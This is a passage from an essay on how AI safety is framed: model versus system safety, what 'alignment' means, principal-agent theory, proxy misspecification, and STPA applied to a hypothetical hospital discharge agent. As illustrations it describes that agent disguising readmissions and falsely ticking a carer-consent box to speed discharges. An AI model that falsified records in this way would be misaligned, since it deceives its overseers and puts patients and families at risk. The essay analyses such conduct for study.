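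Selbst and colleagues suggest going through the traps in reverse, starting with whether to build anything. In their view, researchers need not become sociologists and can go ahead with technical work if they spell out what examining each trap revealed and state the work's limits plainly. This is close to the division-of-labour defence, with a disclosure requirement added. A researcher may leave the dispatcher to somebody else, but has to say so in a form that the housing association will read.

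### What a model cannot know

Better documentation would not close every gap, because a model sometimes lacks the information it would need to behave safely. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the example of phishing emails, which lure people into opening harmful links or attachments. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with the malicious content only on the linked page. The model that writes the email never sees that page, so a developer could keep it from writing phishing emails only by keeping it from writing emails at all.

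They make the same point about disinformation. An adversary could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards, so even a model that never stated a falsehood would help. In their biology example, most questions from somebody who wants to make a weapon would be about general biology, so a model could be sure of not helping only if it refused to assist with any bioengineering. That example also relies on their claim that the dangerous information was already on the internet. Models differ in how much they add to what is already available, so somebody has to check the claim again for each new one.

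Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already catch phishing, whether a person or a model wrote it. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of an account's queries together, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor still want red teams to test models, but mainly for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that turns its own model into a powerful hacking tool may have to admit that it is knowingly releasing something dangerous.

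As this argument shows for misuse, even an honest developer could test a model for years without learning whether its emails will be used for fraud, because that depends on the model's users. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task. They also allow exceptions within misuse. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is wrong whatever anyone does with it, so training a model to refuse requests for it is important.

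The argument mostly doesn't apply to intent alignment, because context outside a system does not determine what the system is trying to do. In the variant where the hospital's agent disguised readmissions, it had the information it needed to recognize that its records were misleading. Missing information may also become less of a problem as one agent does more of a job. An agent that both writes the email and builds the fake web page has enough information to recognize the fraud, though a careful criminal could split the job between two agents.

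Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that aligning and red teaming models is not useless, so the two sides mostly disagree about how much weight to give each level. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people keep believing safety is a model property because it would be convenient if true. Companies would know when a model was ready for release, and courts would know whom to blame. If it is false, nobody has a good way to divide responsibility for misuse, so defenders of the division of labour cannot assume that someone is already responsible for the work outside the model.

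### Safe by whose standard

Even with full information, people can disagree about what they are measuring. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with public arrest photos, it wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon answered that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the score above which the service reports a match, lower than Amazon recommends for high-risk tasks.

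Both sides could be right about the numbers. Amazon judged the service by the uses it had agreed with its customers, and the ACLU judged it by what might happen to a member of the public. Dobbe and colleagues think "safe" is vague here, as "heap" is when someone removes sand one grain at a time. A longer version of the paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), connects three philosophical accounts of vagueness with three ways of responding to AI.

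Dobbe and colleagues compare three approaches to human values with three philosophical views about when a heap stops being a heap. On the first view, there is an exact number of grains at which this happens, though nobody knows it. Dobbe and colleagues see the same attitude in researchers who treat human values as an unknown quantity and try to learn it from people's behaviour, which works badly where behaviour is hard to observe or where observing it amounts to surveillance. On the second view, the world contains no such boundary. They link this view to critics who hold that no single scheme can rank human values, and who therefore reject some systems outright. Rejection may be justified, but it does not by itself produce anything better. On the third view, a heap is whatever a community agrees to call one. They associate this view with fairness researchers, who have produced many competing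 definitions of fairness, and object that it postpones the disagreement and leaves designers or the people affected to deal with it.

Their own proposal uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of parity. Two options are on a par when neither is better, they are not equal either, and the choice still matters. More measurement will not settle such a choice, so somebody has to commit to one option and give reasons. Because an AI system affects many people with different interests, Dobbe and colleagues regard these choices as political and want the people affected to be able to object while the system is still changeable. They ask for channels for dissent, by which they mean feedback that challenges the basis of the design, at four points. In the housing case these would work roughly as follows:

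- When the association decides what the assistant is for, it has to include enough tenants for the decision to be legitimate and still reach a decision.
- When developers choose what the assistant can take into account, they have to decide whether it should know a tenant's age or disability. Without this information it cannot put a frail tenant first, and with it the association keeps a more intrusive file on everybody.
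- When they optimise and test the assistant, they have to check that it meets its specification, and also that it behaves safely among real tenants and staff.
- Once the assistant is in use, tenants need *exit* (the ability to leave) or *voice* (the ability to complain and have an effect). Few tenants can easily change landlord, so voice matters more.

If no consensus emerges, the authors want the option of not designing the system to stay open.

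The Rekognition case shows how a political choice can be treated as an engineering one. Whoever picks a default threshold influences how many innocent people the service will wrongly match, but may think of it as a routine setting. The decision never went to a legislature because nobody noticed that it was a decision. The proposed remedy is less convincing than the diagnosis. Dobbe and colleagues call their framework a conceptual depiction, so it does not show whether dissent channels would change what developers build. People may also never reach a consensus, and if tenants disagree among themselves, not building the assistant favors one group of them.

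### Six problems under one word

The term "AI safety" is also vague. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers the simple view that a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. People in the field often describe its goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems or treat it as a branch of safety engineering, and both habits conflict with that view.

Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, makes a similar complaint on behalf of the AI Objectives Institute, an organisation that tries to direct AI towards human autonomy and flourishing. In different circles, "the alignment problem" can mean any of six things:

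1. preventing a takeover by AI agents that come to pursue goals of their own
2. making an AI system's reasoning intelligible to people
3. making AI good at solving problems as its user or designer specifies them
4. ensuring that AI strengthens human agency and does not erode it
5. getting advanced agents to learn a human utility function, a numerical scale of how much people value different outcomes
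6. ensuring that AI leads to good systemic and long-term results

Anyone who puts one of these six problems at the centre assumes a theory of how it relates to the others. Many mainstream researchers, for example, describe progress on the third problem, reliability, as alignment work, while people worried about takeover dismiss it as ordinary product improvement. Grietzer thinks both groups should state how they expect reliability to affect the risk of takeover.

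One reader of the essay thought more specific terms, such as "interpretability" for the second problem, would be enough. Another defended "alignment" as a useful broad label like "ethics", which also covers people doing very different work. Another reply cited a machine-learning workshop that used the word mostly for task reliability as evidence that people were talking past each other. The complaint applies mainly to writers who leave the word undefined, and Christiano defined it.

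Grietzer mainly criticizes a view he calls the Berkeley Model of Alignment, after work at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in the late 2010s. On this view, advanced AI agents either have a human utility function or want to take over or eliminate humanity, so teaching AI human values both prevents takeover and secures a good future. He concedes that technical researchers hold its assumptions less widely than they did, but thinks the model still influences strategic discussions. He rejects three of its assumptions.

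*Content indifference* is the assumption that engineers can find a way to load values into an AI system regardless of which values they are. Grietzer thinks it just as plausible that a value which is natural under one training method will be very hard to specify under another. If so, the choice of method narrows the choice of values before any public body considers which values to pick. This would be a serious hidden problem for the division-of-labour defence, which assumes that others can choose the target later. Grietzer offers this as a possibility and gives no examples of values that a method failed to load.

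The *value-learning bottleneck* is the assumption that the basic difficulty is teaching AI what people value. Grietzer replies that people can be kind and helpful to friends without fully knowing what those friends care about, so complete knowledge isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because an agent can understand human values without caring about them. He adds that many influential AI systems will be composites of a model, its training, its instructions, its interface and its users' habits, with no single layer of values to correct. These are good objections to the Berkeley Model, but the first two don't apply to intent alignment, which concerns an assistant's motives rather than its knowledge.

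*Context independence* is the assumption that researchers can ignore the social and economic background to AI development. The institute's late founder, Peter Eckersley, worried that markets favour powerful profit-maximising AI systems that harm the public good. If the worry is only that companies will use controllable AI badly, defenders of the narrow problem already agree and leave the matter to governance. The objection is stronger if market pressure also affects how companies train their systems, because the background then changes the technical problem researchers have to solve.

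Grietzer admits that his own picture tacitly assumes an AI system is "at least minimally controllable", since otherwise it could not inherit a corporation's profit motive or increase the corporation's power. An agent that nobody could control would serve the corporation no better than the public. He therefore sees technical safety engineering and institutional reform as complementary, and expects AI's future to depend on both. He also warns that attending only to current harms can blind people to technical risks. For example, teaching AI to understand rich social contexts, as many sociotechnical critics ask, may also make it better at manipulation.

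### The word "only"

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and wrote that "only a sociotechnical approach" can truly limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Nelson had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. At the time, governments had begun to invest in AI safety, and major companies were reportedly doing so while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda could not answer questions such as how to hold AI companies accountable and how to govern the technology.

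They may have meant only that technical work is not enough, which few people in the debate, including Shah and colleagues, would dispute. Grietzer's admission counts against the stronger claim that technical work is unnecessary, because governing a company does little good if the company cannot control its AI. Lazar evidently did not hold the stronger view, since he said after a later workshop at Stanford, according to Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society, that the best hope was to integrate deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

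The remaining reading is that the two kinds of work have to happen together, and that handing results from one group to another will fail. This is true in some of the critics' cases but not others. The housing association can retrain its dispatcher after the developer has delivered the assistant, and an email provider can block phishing without knowing who built the model. But if developers leave disability out of the information the assistant can use, the association may not realise that this is why a frail tenant waited all week for heating. Someone who understands the tenants has to be involved when the developers decide what information to include.

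## Alignment among many principals

The housing association, its tenants, its dispatcher and the developer of the repair assistant want different things, and each knows something the others don't. Economists studied such arrangements long before AI systems could act for anyone. Several writers now use their theories to argue that alignment is a relation among many parties, so whether a system is aligned depends on which parties are meant.

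### What economists mean by a principal-agent problem

In the economic model, a principal delegates a task to an agent, as a landlord does when she hires a plumber. The principal-agent problem is that the agent may not do what the principal would want. *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) traces it to conflicting objectives and private information. The plumber would like to earn more for less work, and the landlord can't check everything he does. If she could, she would pay him only for the right actions, and the conflict wouldn't harm her.

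Information problems take three forms. In *hidden action*, or moral hazard, the agent does something the principal can't observe, as when the plumber works for two hours and bills for three. In *hidden information*, or adverse selection, the agent knows something relevant from the start that the principal doesn't, such as that a difficult-sounding job is easy. *Non-verifiability* means that both of them know the truth but no court can observe it. The landlord and the plumber may both know that a repair is shoddy, but a contract that pays extra for good work is little use if she can't prove the work was bad. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call a variable verifiable when people can write enforceable contracts on it.

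A principal can't insist on knowing everything. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that delegation is useful because the agent has more skill, knowledge or time, and that the principal has to leave it enough freedom to use them. They add that an employer usually has to work around a worker's existing goals, whereas a developer can try to give an AI system the right goals from the start.

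### LaCroix's three axes

LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies the principal-agent model to AI and identifies three axes along which misalignment can arise. The *objectives* axis concerns how well a system's formal target captures what its principal wants. The *information* axis concerns how well people can observe, understand and verify what the system does. The *principals* axis concerns whose interests count. Here LaCroix extends "principal" beyond its economic sense to include both "shareholders", meaning everyone who builds, sells, regulates or uses a system, and "stakeholders", meaning everyone it affects, even if they never delegated anything to it.

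The hospital example shows that fixing one axis does not fix the others. Suppose the managers wanted patients to recover faster but told the agent only to empty beds sooner. Their objective would be wrong even if everyone could see what the agent was doing and agreed on the aim. If the agent had a sensible target but disguised its readmissions, the managers would lack information. In the original case, the target matched the managers' wishes and they could see the figures, but the system served them at the families' expense.

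LaCroix's main example, predictive policing, involves all three axes. Police want to reduce crime by sending officers where they are needed. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one gets 60 of every 100 patrols. If arrests follow patrols, that district produces 60% of the arrests, and software that allocates patrols by arrests will send 60 there again, never detecting that the districts have equal crime. If it instead concentrates patrols on whichever district has more arrests, the gap grows, which is the loop LaCroix describes. The arrest data also hide the problem, and the residents it affects most have the least power to correct it.

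His account of information is less convincing. He places "inner alignment", whether a system's learned goals match the ones its developers specified, on the information axis, and holds that an AI system has no values beyond the objectives people program. But managers who could see that their agent meant to disguise readmissions would still need a way to train an agent that doesn't cheat. Christiano is most concerned with that training problem, which has no separate axis.

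LaCroix also says that in economics, conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. Laffont and Martimort agree that they aren't sufficient, since a fully informed principal could write a contract that overcomes the conflict, but they treat conflicting goals as necessary. Economists have a separate theory, the theory of teams, for people who share a goal and need to coordinate what they know. The distinction affects the remedy, because the dispatcher who ignores South's emergencies may need better information or a reason to care, and neither can replace the other.

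LaCroix concludes from the three axes that alignment is a matter of governance. He thinks people can only manage misalignment over time, because objectives will always be incomplete, systems partly opaque and principals divided. Regulators and liability rules can influence objectives. Audits and incident reports can spread information, and public consultation can widen the set of people whose interests count. He would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs, instead of just whether it is aligned.

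This conclusion is strongest for the principals axis, because no improvement to a model can settle whose interests should prevail. On the other two axes, better training targets and better tools for inspecting models would solve part of the problem, and LaCroix says that his account complements such research. He also expects alignment to become harder as systems grow more general, spread more widely and affect more varied people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which has a narrow target and few direct stakeholders. The example can't show which of these features made alignment easier, because laboratories can also check a predicted structure, and a system with checkable answers might be easy to align however many stakeholders it had.

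### How contracts survive their gaps

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that AI researchers should learn from how people, such as landlords and plumbers, manage with contracts that leave almost everything out. An ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, describing them all would cost too much, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Even a simple order for peas omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. A reward function, which assigns a numerical score to an AI system's actions, has gaps for similar reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers should routinely expect misspecified rewards.

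*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) discusses a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. Its reward covers only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks around it, because she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed. Law and custom have added an unwritten term to her contract. *Law Informs Code* (2022) describes one way the law does this, by filling gaps with standards such as "reasonable" that apply to situations the parties never discussed.

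Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI that can predict what the people around it would condemn, and that counts that condemnation against an action. They do not suggest writing a community's norms into the robot, because the right answer varies too much. Breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Their analysis of courts and customs thus leads to a technical research programme. Language models have since made part of it easier, because they learn a great deal about human norms from text, though a model that can predict condemnation may still give it no weight.

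Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI to read a community's set of norms, "whatever its content", so the results of their proposal depend on how good those norms are. If nobody in a town blamed a hospital for sending patients home early, an agent that read the town's norms perfectly would keep sending them home early. Somebody would have to change the norm to help the patients' families.

### The operator and everyone else

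Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system is *directly* aligned when its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on other people. It is *socially* aligned when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects. Only social alignment accounts for externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who did not agree to them.

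"Aligned with Whom? Direct and Social Goals for AI Systems" gives the example of an operator called Mark, who builds a system to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it also increases political polarisation. If he carries on regardless, the system is directly aligned but socially misaligned. If the polarisation dismays him, the system is also directly misaligned, because he gave it too narrow a goal. Direct alignment is therefore broader than Christiano's intent alignment, under which a system trying to do what Mark wants could count as aligned even if it didn't know what he cared about.

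A socially aligned system can still harm some people. A company that uses AI to win customers from a rival harms the rival, but most societies allow this as long as the company obeys the law. Korinek and Balwit want governments and others to enforce existing norms on operators who break them, and to create new norms where AI causes harms that the old ones don't cover. Their vocabulary describes the hospital better than LaCroix's does, because the families bore an externality without being the agent's principals in the usual sense. Their vocabulary also keeps direct alignment as a separate problem with its own solutions, so a defender of the division of labour could accept it.

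### Leaving a group out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result suggesting that leaving somebody out of a system's objective can make them worse off than before. In its model, one person cares about several features of the world that compete for limited resources. She gives a robot a proxy, a stand-in for what she wants, that mentions only some of these features. Under certain conditions, a robot that keeps maximising the proxy eventually makes her worse off than she was at the start, and there is no limit to how much worse.

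At the 2023 Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell suggested treating each feature as something a different person cares about (Valenzuela and Harding 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). He argued that if a recommender system ignores one person's feature, that person ends up worse off, rather than just missing the benefits.

Suppose three groups share a budget of 9, and group *i* receives *x*ᵢ. Total welfare is *W* = ln *x*₁ + ln *x*₂ + ln *x*₃. Because of the logarithm, an extra unit adds less welfare when a group already has more, so moving a little from a richer group to a poorer one raises *W*. The best division is therefore (3, 3, 3). Now suppose the system leaves out group 3 and maximises only the proxy *P* = ln *x*₁ + ln *x*₂.

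| Division of the budget | Proxy *P* | True welfare *W* |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3) | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| (4.475, 4.475, 0.05) | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| (4.495, 4.495, 0.01) | 3.01 | −1.60 |

Groups 1 and 2 cannot raise *P* above 2 ln 4.5, or about 3.008. As group 3's share approaches zero, the last reductions give groups 1 and 2 almost nothing, while *W* falls without limit.

The damage can follow real improvement. If the system starts from (1, 1, 7), maximising *P* first raises *W* from 1.95 to 3.30, because groups 1 and 2 need the resources more. By the time group 3's resources have fallen to about 0.38, *W* is back at 1.95 and still falling. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a simple model of a recommender system that optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality while ignoring content diversity and community well-being.

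The proof has two steps. First, suppose the system settles on a division that gives group 3 more than its minimum. The system could then raise *P* by moving a little from group 3 to group 1, so it would not have settled there. Therefore, if the system settles anywhere, group 3 is at its minimum. This step alone shows that exclusion hurts group 3, regardless of how anyone adds up welfare across groups.

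The second step shows that raising *P* far enough pushes total welfare, *W*, below any level, however low. For example, among the divisions where *W* is at least 0, the highest possible *P* is about 2.997. From that division, the system can still raise *P* by moving resources from group 3 to group 1, and *W* must then fall below 0. The same reasoning works for any other level.

### What the result assumes

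The theorem requires that, for every level of welfare, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world too much in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable. In the example, scarcity and diminishing returns together ensure this. If welfare were *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃, the condition would fail. The division (4.5, 4.5, 0) would score 9, the same as (3, 3, 3), even though group 3 would have lost everything.

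Group 3's minimum also has to be low enough. If the law guaranteed it at least 1 unit, the system would stop at (4, 4, 1), where *W* is 2.77. That is worse than 3.30, but the loss is limited. A legal entitlement can therefore protect people the objective leaves out, if the system or its operator obeys the law.

The features must also be independent, meaning that the system can reduce one without reducing the others. Valenzuela and Harding report that some members of the workshop audience doubted how well the formal details fit real systems. Relaxing this assumption might avoid the conclusion. Suppose groups 1 and 3 live on the same street, so that the system can't give a unit to one without spending another unit on the other. Maximising *P* then leads to (2.25, 4.5, 2.25), where *W* is 3.13. Group 3 gets less than its best share, but it is protected because the objective includes its neighbours.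 Exclusion is most dangerous for people whose lives have little connection to those of the people the system serves.

Finally, the result assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person in their model can do better if the robot must leave the unmentioned features as they were. In the three-group example, this rule would move the system from (1, 7, 1) to (4, 4, 1), which raises *W* but keeps group 3 at 1. The person can also revise the proxy at regular intervals, naming whichever features matter most then. This guarantees some improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Combining the two methods in the right way leads to the best possible state.

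Revising the proxy works in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because all the features matter to the same person, who has good reason to notice when one of them collapses. When the features matter to different people, groups 1 and 2 may control the revisions and see no need for any, because the system has served them well. Group 3 then needs the power to change the objective or stop the system, or someone who will do so on its behalf. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Their theorem describes an idealised optimiser, so it is a reason to look for this kind of harm in real systems but not evidence of how often it happens.

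### One agreed specification

A defender of the technical framing can reply that adding group 3 to the objective solves the problem. If all the groups agree on one specification, the system again has a single target, which engineers can work on making it pursue. Korinek and Balwit accept in principle that social alignment would reduce to direct alignment if society had a complete ranking of the options and ran the system itself.

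A group may have no single ranking of preferences to give an AI system. Suppose three equal blocks of tenants disagree about which repairs should come first. The first block wants heating, then damp, then lifts. The second wants damp, then lifts, then heating, and the third wants lifts, then heating, then damp. A majority puts heating above damp, a majority puts damp above lifts, and a majority puts lifts above heating, so voting produces a circle with no overall order. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining individual rankings reliably avoids this problem except letting one person dictate.

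People can escape the circle by taking into account how much each option matters to each group, for example by using the sum of logarithms, but that sum already includes a decision about how to weigh one group's loss against another's gain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue more generally that any coherent measure of social welfare requires collective judgements about which values to pursue, so it will be misaligned with some people's values.

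Korinek and Balwit fall back on a *partial* ordering, which ranks only the options on which society broadly agrees. Most people agree that saving lives is good, for example, and human rights reflect this kind of agreement. On their definition, a system is socially aligned if it never contradicts this partial ordering. The standard is sensible and engineers could work with it, but it doesn't cover contested cases, and agreement shrinks as the group grows. Society may be content to leave some of those cases to operators. In others, such as how much care a hospital may shift to families, people will object whatever the operator does, and only some process of government can settle the dispute.

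A specification that everyone accepts is still a proxy, so it can omit things nobody thought of, and small errors in it can matter a great deal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which the objective gives a slight reward for reaching an intermediate step. The system earns the most reward by staying at that step indefinitely, and never pursues the goal the step was supposed to serve. LaCroix argues that agreeing on a fair procedure for choosing the specification would not remove such errors either.

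People's preferences also change after they have agreed on a specification. Korinek and Balwit imagine a perfectly altruistic operator who tries to carry out what society wants. Once his understanding of society's preferences is wrong or out of date, he becomes a dictator, which they see as a serious risk wherever no democratic process can correct him.

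## The safety-engineering approach: analysing the whole system

Correcting a target that harms people requires someone who can see the harm and has the power to act on it. Safety engineers have long experience in checking whether a system includes such a person. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed an approach that starts from accidents in which nothing broke. She developed it for software-heavy systems such as spacecraft and airliners, and several AI researchers have since adopted it.

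### Accidents in which nothing breaks

NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to run its descent engines until it touched down and then switch them off at once, so it carried sensitive sensors on its legs to detect the landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody put it into the software's requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the planet. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), points out that the lander's components met their requirements and worked as designed.

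*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a less serious case. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on the state's ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, even though the device and the ferries were both working properly.

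Traditional safety analysis would handle either case poorly. Engineers divide a system into components, estimate how often each one fails, and combine the estimates. If a leak needs two valves to fail, and each fails once in 1,000 uses, the leak should happen once in a million uses, provided the failures are independent. Leveson and Thomas accept that this method works well enough for older electromechanical equipment. But it assumes that accidents come from failures and that failures happen at random, and software errors fit neither assumption. The method can mislead even for hardware. One manufacturer calculated that its lithium-ion aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of them malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

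The lander's software had a bad specification, as the hospital's agent had a bad goal, so a defender of the technical framing could call the lander's failure a specification problem. But the software team could not have found the gap by checking the software against its requirements. Somebody had to consider the legs, the sensors and the software together to find it.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a component will behave as specified over time and under given conditions, and engineers can measure it for a single valve. Whether the valve is safe depends on where it is and what it is connected to. A gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping centre, but firing it is safe only in the desert.

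For alignment, this means that a model which meets its specification is one working component. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) treat good scores on benchmarks for safety, fairness or alignment as properties of a component, which are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, and AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance. Intent alignment is also a property of a component. Like a sincere pilot, an agent that sincerely tries to do what its operator wants can still contribute to an accident.

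### Dobbe's reply to the International AI Safety Report

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who also worked on the analysis of the Rekognition dispute, brought this distinction into AI policy. In early 2025, 96 experts published the International AI Safety Report, which covers the risks of general-purpose AI and technical ways to reduce them. A week later, Dobbe (2025) replied in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the report confused the reliability of models with safety, though he welcomed its brief acknowledgement that system-safety methods were needed.

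He argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary. It is not sufficient because an accurate face-recognition system can help a malicious operator persecute people reliably. It is not necessary because aviation uses weather predictions that are sometimes wrong. Crews can correct the predictions with live measurements, and they train for sudden changes. The weather example is more useful because defenders of the narrow problem already expect the law to deal with malicious operators, but have less to say about when an unreliable model is good enough.

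Dobbe also objects that the drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI put technical and non-technical measures in separate working groups. He sees this as an old mistake, in which engineers study one half of a system, social scientists study the other, and both neglect how the two halves interact.

He concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because safety requirements come from a particular context of use and a general-purpose model has none. His argument supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody can certify such a model as safe for every use. By his own weather example, people can build a safe system around an imperfect component. His practical advice is more moderate, as he thinks many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler models that engineers can analyse.

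### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson's alternative to the chain of failures is STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. On this model, accidents happen when nobody adequately enforces the constraints that keep a system out of dangerous states. This can happen because of a broken part, a missing rule, a late message or a false belief. In STAMP, "control" includes safety locks, procedures, training, insurance, law and organisational culture, as well as giving orders.

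Analysts describe a system as a *hierarchical control structure*, a set of feedback loops arranged in levels. Each controller acts on the level below and receives information back from it. For example, air traffic controllers instruct a flight crew, the crew instructs the aircraft's automation, and the automation works the brakes. Controllers at higher levels have goals that those below them lack. If every airline chose its own landing times, too many aircraft might arrive at Chicago at 5 pm, so air traffic control manages the traffic as a whole, even if some flights have to take a slower route. The analysis also has to allow for instructions not being followed, since pilots may disregard air traffic control to keep a flight safe.

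*Engineering a Safer World* gives four conditions for controlling anything:

- The controller has a goal.
- It can affect the state of the process.
- It has a model of the process, meaning some representation of its current state and of what different actions would do.
- It can observe the process.

Many accidents come from a wrong model of the system's state. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* wanted a safe voyage and could have kept the ship at its mooring, but he sailed because he thought the car-deck doors were shut.

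### Analysing the hospital

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the procedure for finding such problems before an accident. In the hospital case, an AI agent shortened patients' stays, and relatives and visiting nurses took on much of the care. Here is a simplified version of what analysts might have done before the hospital switched the agent on.

They begin with *losses*. A loss is the loss of anything a stakeholder values, if that stakeholder finds it unacceptable, and at this stage analysts leave causes out. The hospital's list might be:

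- A patient dies or suffers injury, on the ward or at home.
- A relative loses income or health.
- Somebody who needs a nurse or a hospital bed goes without.

Nothing in the managers' instruction to the agent protects a relative's income.

The next step is to identify *hazards*, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. This requires deciding where the system ends, a question that caused trouble for the sociotechnical framing earlier. Leveson and Thomas suggest, as a working rule, including the parts that the designers can at least partly control. Engineers at a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material but cannot change the wind. Similarly, the hospital cannot make a daughter's employer give her paid leave, but it can decide when her father goes home and what help it arranges. Her employer is therefore outside the system,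 but her lost wages still count as a loss.

This example uses two hazards. In a *care gap*, a patient is at home and needs more care than anyone has agreed to give. In a *bed shortage*, a patient who needs a hospital bed cannot get one. "A patient is recovering at home" would not count as a hazard because, like "an aircraft is in flight", it describes the system working normally.

Analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint. Everyone who goes home must have the care they need from people who have agreed to give it, and everyone who needs a bed must get one. Analysts also add constraints for when prevention fails. For example, somebody must notice and close any gap in care.

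They then draw the control structure. The table gives the four conditions for each party, as they apply to what happens after a patient goes home.

| Party | Goal | Power to act | Model of life at home | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Shorter stays, no more readmissions | Set the agent's target | Patients who don't come back are fine | Average stay, readmission rate |
| AI agent | The managers' target | Proposes discharges, books scans, prepares forms | Whatever the patient's record implies | Hospital records |
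| Ward doctor | The patient's recovery | Approves or refuses a discharge | Somebody has checked the home | The patient, until discharge |
| Visiting nurses | The recovery of patients on their list | Visit and treat those patients | Accurate for homes they visit | Homes they visit |
| Relatives | The patient's recovery, keeping their own jobs | None over the discharge or the target | Accurate | Everything at home |

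The relatives see what happens in the homes but cannot change anything, while the people who can change the target do not see it. Leveson and Thomas say that just drawing the structure can reveal this kind of flaw, where one party acts without the feedback it needs and another receives feedback it cannot act on.

The analysts now go through each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways, and require every entry to state the real circumstances that make the action unsafe:

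- *Not given*: the agent does not propose discharge for a patient who has recovered while others wait for a bed.
- *Given*: the agent proposes discharge for a patient who needs help all day when nobody has agreed to provide it.
- *Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order*: the agent proposes discharge before the nursing service has accepted the patient.
- *Lasting too long or stopping too soon*: the agent's order for home nursing ends after a week, while the patient still cannot wash unaided.

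The first leads to a bed shortage and the others to a care gap. The analysis treats people's decisions in the same way. For example, managers might keep the target while care gaps multiply.

Finally, analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a sound instruction might not be carried out. Suppose the agent proposes to send home a man who needs help all day. His record lists a wife at the same address, and the agent assumes she can care for him. The record omits that she is 84 and cannot lift him. The ward doctor could refuse, but is judging whether the man is medically fit and assumes that somebody has checked the home. The hospital's staff, meanwhile, take the doctor's signature to mean that everything is in order. Leveson and Thomas warn that responsibility can become diffuse in this way when several controllers act on one process. For the same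 reason, the families got little protection from the fact that the agent never discharged anyone a doctor wanted to keep.

In another scenario, the agent is dishonest. It ticks a box on the discharge form to confirm that a carer has agreed, without asking the carer, because asking would delay the discharge. Analysts can specify a constraint forbidding this, but STPA contains no method for training an agent to comply. The narrow technical problem therefore remains within the analysis as one way a constraint can fail.

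### A hazard that no single test case contains

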